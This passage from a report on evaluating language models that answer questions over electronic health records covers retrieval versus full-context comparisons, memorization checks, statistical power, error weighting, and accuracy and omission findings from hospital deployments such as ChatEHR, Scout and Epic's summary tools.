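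A comparison also needs to define "full context" for records longer than the model's context window. Many experiments drop the oldest notes, which loses old evidence. ChatEHR instead splits a long record into parts, has the model process them in parallel and combines the responses. This keeps the old evidence but may separate two notes that the model needs to compare.

### Separating search errors from reading errors

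A wrong answer can mean that the search missed the evidence or that the model misread it. Evaluators can use the marked passages to tell which happened. In an invented test with 400 answerable questions, the model gets 360 right with the marked passages, 300 with retrieval and 312 with full context. The table divides the questions by whether all the evidence reached the model.

| Method and evidence | Questions | Right with marked passages | Right with this method | Answers lost |
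|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, all evidence found | 320 | 292 | 280 | 12 |
| Retrieval, some evidence missed | 80 | 68 | 20 | 48 |
| Full context, all evidence in the window | 370 | 334 | 306 | 28 |
| Full context, some evidence outside it | 30 | 26 | 6 | 20 |

Retrieval lost 60 correct answers compared with the marked passages. For 48 of these, the search missed some of the evidence, so the obvious fix is to improve the search. For the other 12, the prompt included the evidence, but the surrounding passages probably kept the model from using it. Full context lost 48 correct answers. A larger window could recover about 20 of them. For the other 28, the model failed to use evidence that was in the prompt.

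The model also got 40 questions wrong when given only the marked passages. A better search or a larger context window is unlikely to fix those errors, which may come from poor reasoning or a faulty reference answer. A clinician has to read each one to find out which.

The two methods have similar totals in this example, 75% and 78%, but they need different fixes. A hospital that saw only those totals might buy a larger context window when it needed a better search.

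This method depends on careful marking. Clinical notes contain many copies of the same statement, so the scorer should accept any copy that would support the answer. The marked passages should keep their dates and section titles, because the model may fail without that context. The losses are net figures, since the model can answer some questions correctly with the retrieved passages but incorrectly with the marked ones.

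### Controlling for memorized records

A model may have seen a public database such as MIMIC in training, and the simplest check is to ask it the questions without the record. When AlMannaa and colleagues tested models on EHRNoteQA without the notes, the models got up to 59% of the multiple-choice questions right but scored at most 9.7 out of 100 for correctness on the free-text version. Models that had memorized the patients should have done reasonably well on both, so most of the 59% probably came from picking plausible options.

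This check can mislead when a model declines to answer. On RadQA's radiology questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 39 for correctness without notes, and the 32B version scored 4. AlMannaa and colleagues take such results as a sign that smaller models memorize more. But the larger model was probably declining to answer, because its answers scored 10 for similarity to the reference, while the smaller model's scored 71 even though most were wrong.

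Changing the record is a stronger check of whether a model uses it. If researchers replace every "warfarin 5 mg" with "warfarin 4 mg", a model that uses the record will answer 4 mg. An answer of 5 mg comes from memorized data or a guess. The researchers have to edit every copy of the dose, along with any blood test result that would be implausible at the new dose.

A model is unlikely to have memorized a hospital's unpublished records, but it can often guess what they contain, for example that a patient with diabetes takes metformin. Correct guesses raise the scores of both retrieval and long context, which tends to hide differences between them.

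### Settings, failed outputs and raters

Researchers have to choose the chunk size, the number of chunks and the prompt before the final test, using data from other patients. Otherwise the best score will partly reflect luck. Suppose six retrieval settings each have a true accuracy of 65% and are tested on the same 200 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the six scores would be about 4 points too high on average. The real bias is smaller because the settings share their questions, but it could still decide a close comparison. AlMannaa and colleagues ran their significance test on the retrieval setting with the best average for each dataset and model, so the test doesn't correct for that selection.

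The separate set also has to be large enough. Stinard tuned some of EpiKG's search weights by hand on 20 questions, where one answer changes the score by five points. The full-context method should get the same amount of tuning, for example by adjusting its prompt and the order of the notes.

Blank, truncated and unreadable outputs should count as failures in the main score, since a clinician who gets one has no answer. The report should also say how many there were and how accurate the remaining answers were, because a model that crashes on long prompts needs a different fix from one that misreads them. The accuracy of the remaining answers can't replace the main score, because failures may be concentrated among patients with the longest records.

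Raters must not be able to tell which system wrote an answer. Random labels such as A and B aren't enough if one system always writes headings and the other writes prose. In the Scout trial, Gao and colleagues removed names, put all the work into one template and showed it to the raters in random order. Researchers can also check the blinding by asking raters to guess which system wrote each answer. If the raters do much better than chance, the blinding has failed. Stinard's physician ratings would probably have failed this check, because a model with no record often hedged or declined to answer.

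More than one clinician should rate each answer, and researchers should report how often the raters agreed. In the review by Zhao and colleagues, only 26 of the 94 studies with human raters reported agreement.

### How many questions are enough?

When two systems answer the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong, called discordant pairs, can show which system is better. The table divides the 50 questions on which Stinard compared EpiKG with a model given no record, according to which systems got them right. An answer counts as right only if both outside physicians judged it right.

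| | Right with EpiKG | Wrong with EpiKG |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without the record** | 8 | 4 |
| **Wrong without the record** | 15 | 23 |

There are 19 discordant pairs, of which 15 favor EpiKG and 4 favor the model without the record. If the two were equally good, each pair would be like the toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test calculates the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

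$$p=2\times\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{19}{k}}{2^{19}}=\frac{2\times 5{,}036}{524{,}288}=0.019$$

A split like this would occur by luck about 2% of the time. Stinard made this the main comparison only after the results were in, which was a reasonable response to an outside reviewer's objection to Stinard's role as a rater. Still, a hospital should name its main comparison in advance, because five set-ups and several types of question offer many chances to find a low p-value.

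The test assumes that the pairs are independent, and questions about one patient usually aren't. If a patient's notes have an odd layout that breaks the search, retrieval may fail on all of that patient's questions at once. For $m$ questions per patient, the design effect estimates how many times more questions the study needs:

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between results for the same patient. ClinicalBench averages 9.3 questions per patient. If $\rho$ were 0.1, $D$ would be 1.83, and the benchmark's 400 questions would provide about as much information as 219 independent ones.

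Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole patients instead of single questions when they calculate the uncertainty. Stinard does so for the keyword scores, but notes that 43 patients are rather few for the method and cites advice to have at least 50.

The number of questions needed also depends on how often the methods disagree. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is

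$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\psi}{\delta^2}\times D$$

where $\psi$ is the share of discordant pairs. The table gives the numbers for a difference of 5 points, with $\rho$ at 0.1.

| Share of discordant pairs | One question per patient | Five per patient | Ten per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 440 | 600 |
| 20% | 630 | 880 | 1,190 |
| 30% | 940 | 1,320 | 1,790 |

A hospital therefore needs between several hundred and nearly two thousand questions. Adding patients helps more than adding questions about the same patients, although clinicians need time to read each new chart. A small pilot can provide rough estimates of $\psi$ and $\rho$.

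Many published ties between retrieval and long context don't rule out a real difference. In the Munich myeloma study, repeated search and full context tied on 469 questions. If the methods disagreed on a fifth of the questions, a study of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more.

Often the hospital wants to know whether the cheaper method is good enough, not whether it is better. It should then set the largest acceptable loss in advance and check that the confidence interval for the difference between the methods rules out a larger one. Gao and colleagues did this for Scout, with a limit of half a point on a ten-point scale. If the two methods are equally good, showing that retrieval is no more than 5 points worse takes about as many questions as the table gives.

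### Weighting harmful errors

Accuracy treats a wrong clinic date and a missed penicillin allergy as equal. A weighted score can separate them. Stinard proposes

$$S=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i e_i$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The weight $w_i$ is 2 when the answer presents an absent or denied condition as present, and 1 for any other error. Stinard calls the 2 a reasonable default and leaves testing other values to later work.

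How errors are weighted can decide which method scores better. Suppose retrieval makes 10 errors of the heavier kind and 10 others, while full context makes 4 and 22. Retrieval scores better if all errors count equally, but full context scores better if each heavier error counts more than twice as much as each of the others.

| Weight of the heavier errors | Retrieval's total | Full context's total | Better method |
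|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 26 | Retrieval |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | Tie |
| 5 | 60 | 42 | Full context |

The weight given to a serious error reflects how many minor errors someone would accept to avoid it, so no experiment can establish the right value. Clinicians, and preferably patients too, should set the weights before they see the results. The report can then show whether the ranking changes as the weights vary over a reasonable range.

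Stinard's rule also puts some errors in the wrong group. Missing a real allergy gets a weight of 1, though it could kill the patient, while wrongly reporting a past cold gets a weight of 2. Rating the likely consequence of each error would be better, but clinicians disagree about that as well. Stanford University (2026) describes an AI-written discharge summary that mentioned a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The summary left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the oral drug only as prevention, for an unrelated condition. One physician thought the summary was likely to cause moderate harm, while independent reviewers found no risk.

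### What hospitals have found in use

ChatEHR has the most detailed published monitoring of a tool that puts a patient's whole record into the model's context. In its first three months of general use, from September 2025, 1,075 trained users held 23,000 sessions. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* reports more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions by July 2026.

Shah and colleagues checked 719 of its summaries with an automatic method adapted from VeriFact. They found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 1.60 contradicted the record and 0.73 had no support in it. Half of the summaries had at most one such claim, so a minority with many errors must have raised the average. In a manual review during the earlier pilot, most errors concerned the order of events, numbers, who had done something, or the overall plan of care.

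The true number of errors may be lower. Gao and colleagues used a similar method on Scout, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, then checked all 187 claims from five outputs by hand. The judge flagged 17 claims, but the chart supported 11 of them. If the same share of Stanford's flags were false, its summaries would average about 0.8 unsupported claims. This estimate is rough because Stanford used a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 17 flagged claims is a very small sample.

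Stanford's count, however, leaves out omissions, which clinicians often report as the bigger problem. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, had ten physicians in San Diego test a summary tool from Epic, a leading vendor of record software. The physicians' comments on 147 summaries included 46 reports of missing information and five of hallucinated or wrong information, such as the wrong severity for a narrowed heart valve. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits. The tool used the original GPT-4, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, so sometimes only two notes fit. Current tools should be able to take in more notes, but some of the missing facts were in notes that the model had received.

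Newer tests show the same pattern. In Stanford University's pilot, feedback on 100 discharge summaries identified omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a surgical team rated summaries of 62 charts in September 2025. It gave 84% a high score for accuracy but rated 45% negatively for leaving out relevant information.

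The Scout trial is stronger evidence because it had a control group. Twenty staff members completed 200 chart-review tasks, half with Scout and half with the ordinary record system. Scout cut the typical task time from 9.7 to 6.0 minutes. Blinded physicians rated the work done with Scout 0.84 points higher for completeness on a ten-point scale and about the same for accuracy. The physician who rated each specialty's work had also written its tasks, and a clinician checked Scout's output before submitting it. The trial therefore measured the work clinicians produced with Scout rather than Scout's unchecked answers, and it didn't compare retrieval with long context.

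User feedback is a poor substitute for such tests. Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave any, and Scout's users rated 4.2% of its answers. In *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, Griot found that feedback on another hospital's assistant fell once it was in routine use. Users also can't report an omission they don't know about. Early testers may also be unusually keen. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* describes a pilot of Epic's tool at NYU Langone Health in New York with 22 clinicians, all volunteers who had taken part in earlier digital projects.

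Usage figures are even weaker evidence of accuracy. An Epic spokesperson quoted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) said that clinicians use its patient summaries more than 16 million times a month, but gave no error rate. UCLA's registered trial, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, tests Epic's outpatient summaries with 284 physicians. Its main outcome is the physicians' own rating of their mental workload, which could fall even if the summaries left out something important.

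How much clinicians edit a draft can also be a misleading measure of its quality. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a test of another Epic tool on 100 hospital admissions. Residents changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI's drafts. To learn how many errors get past the clinician, a hospital would have to compare a sample of signed notes with the full record.
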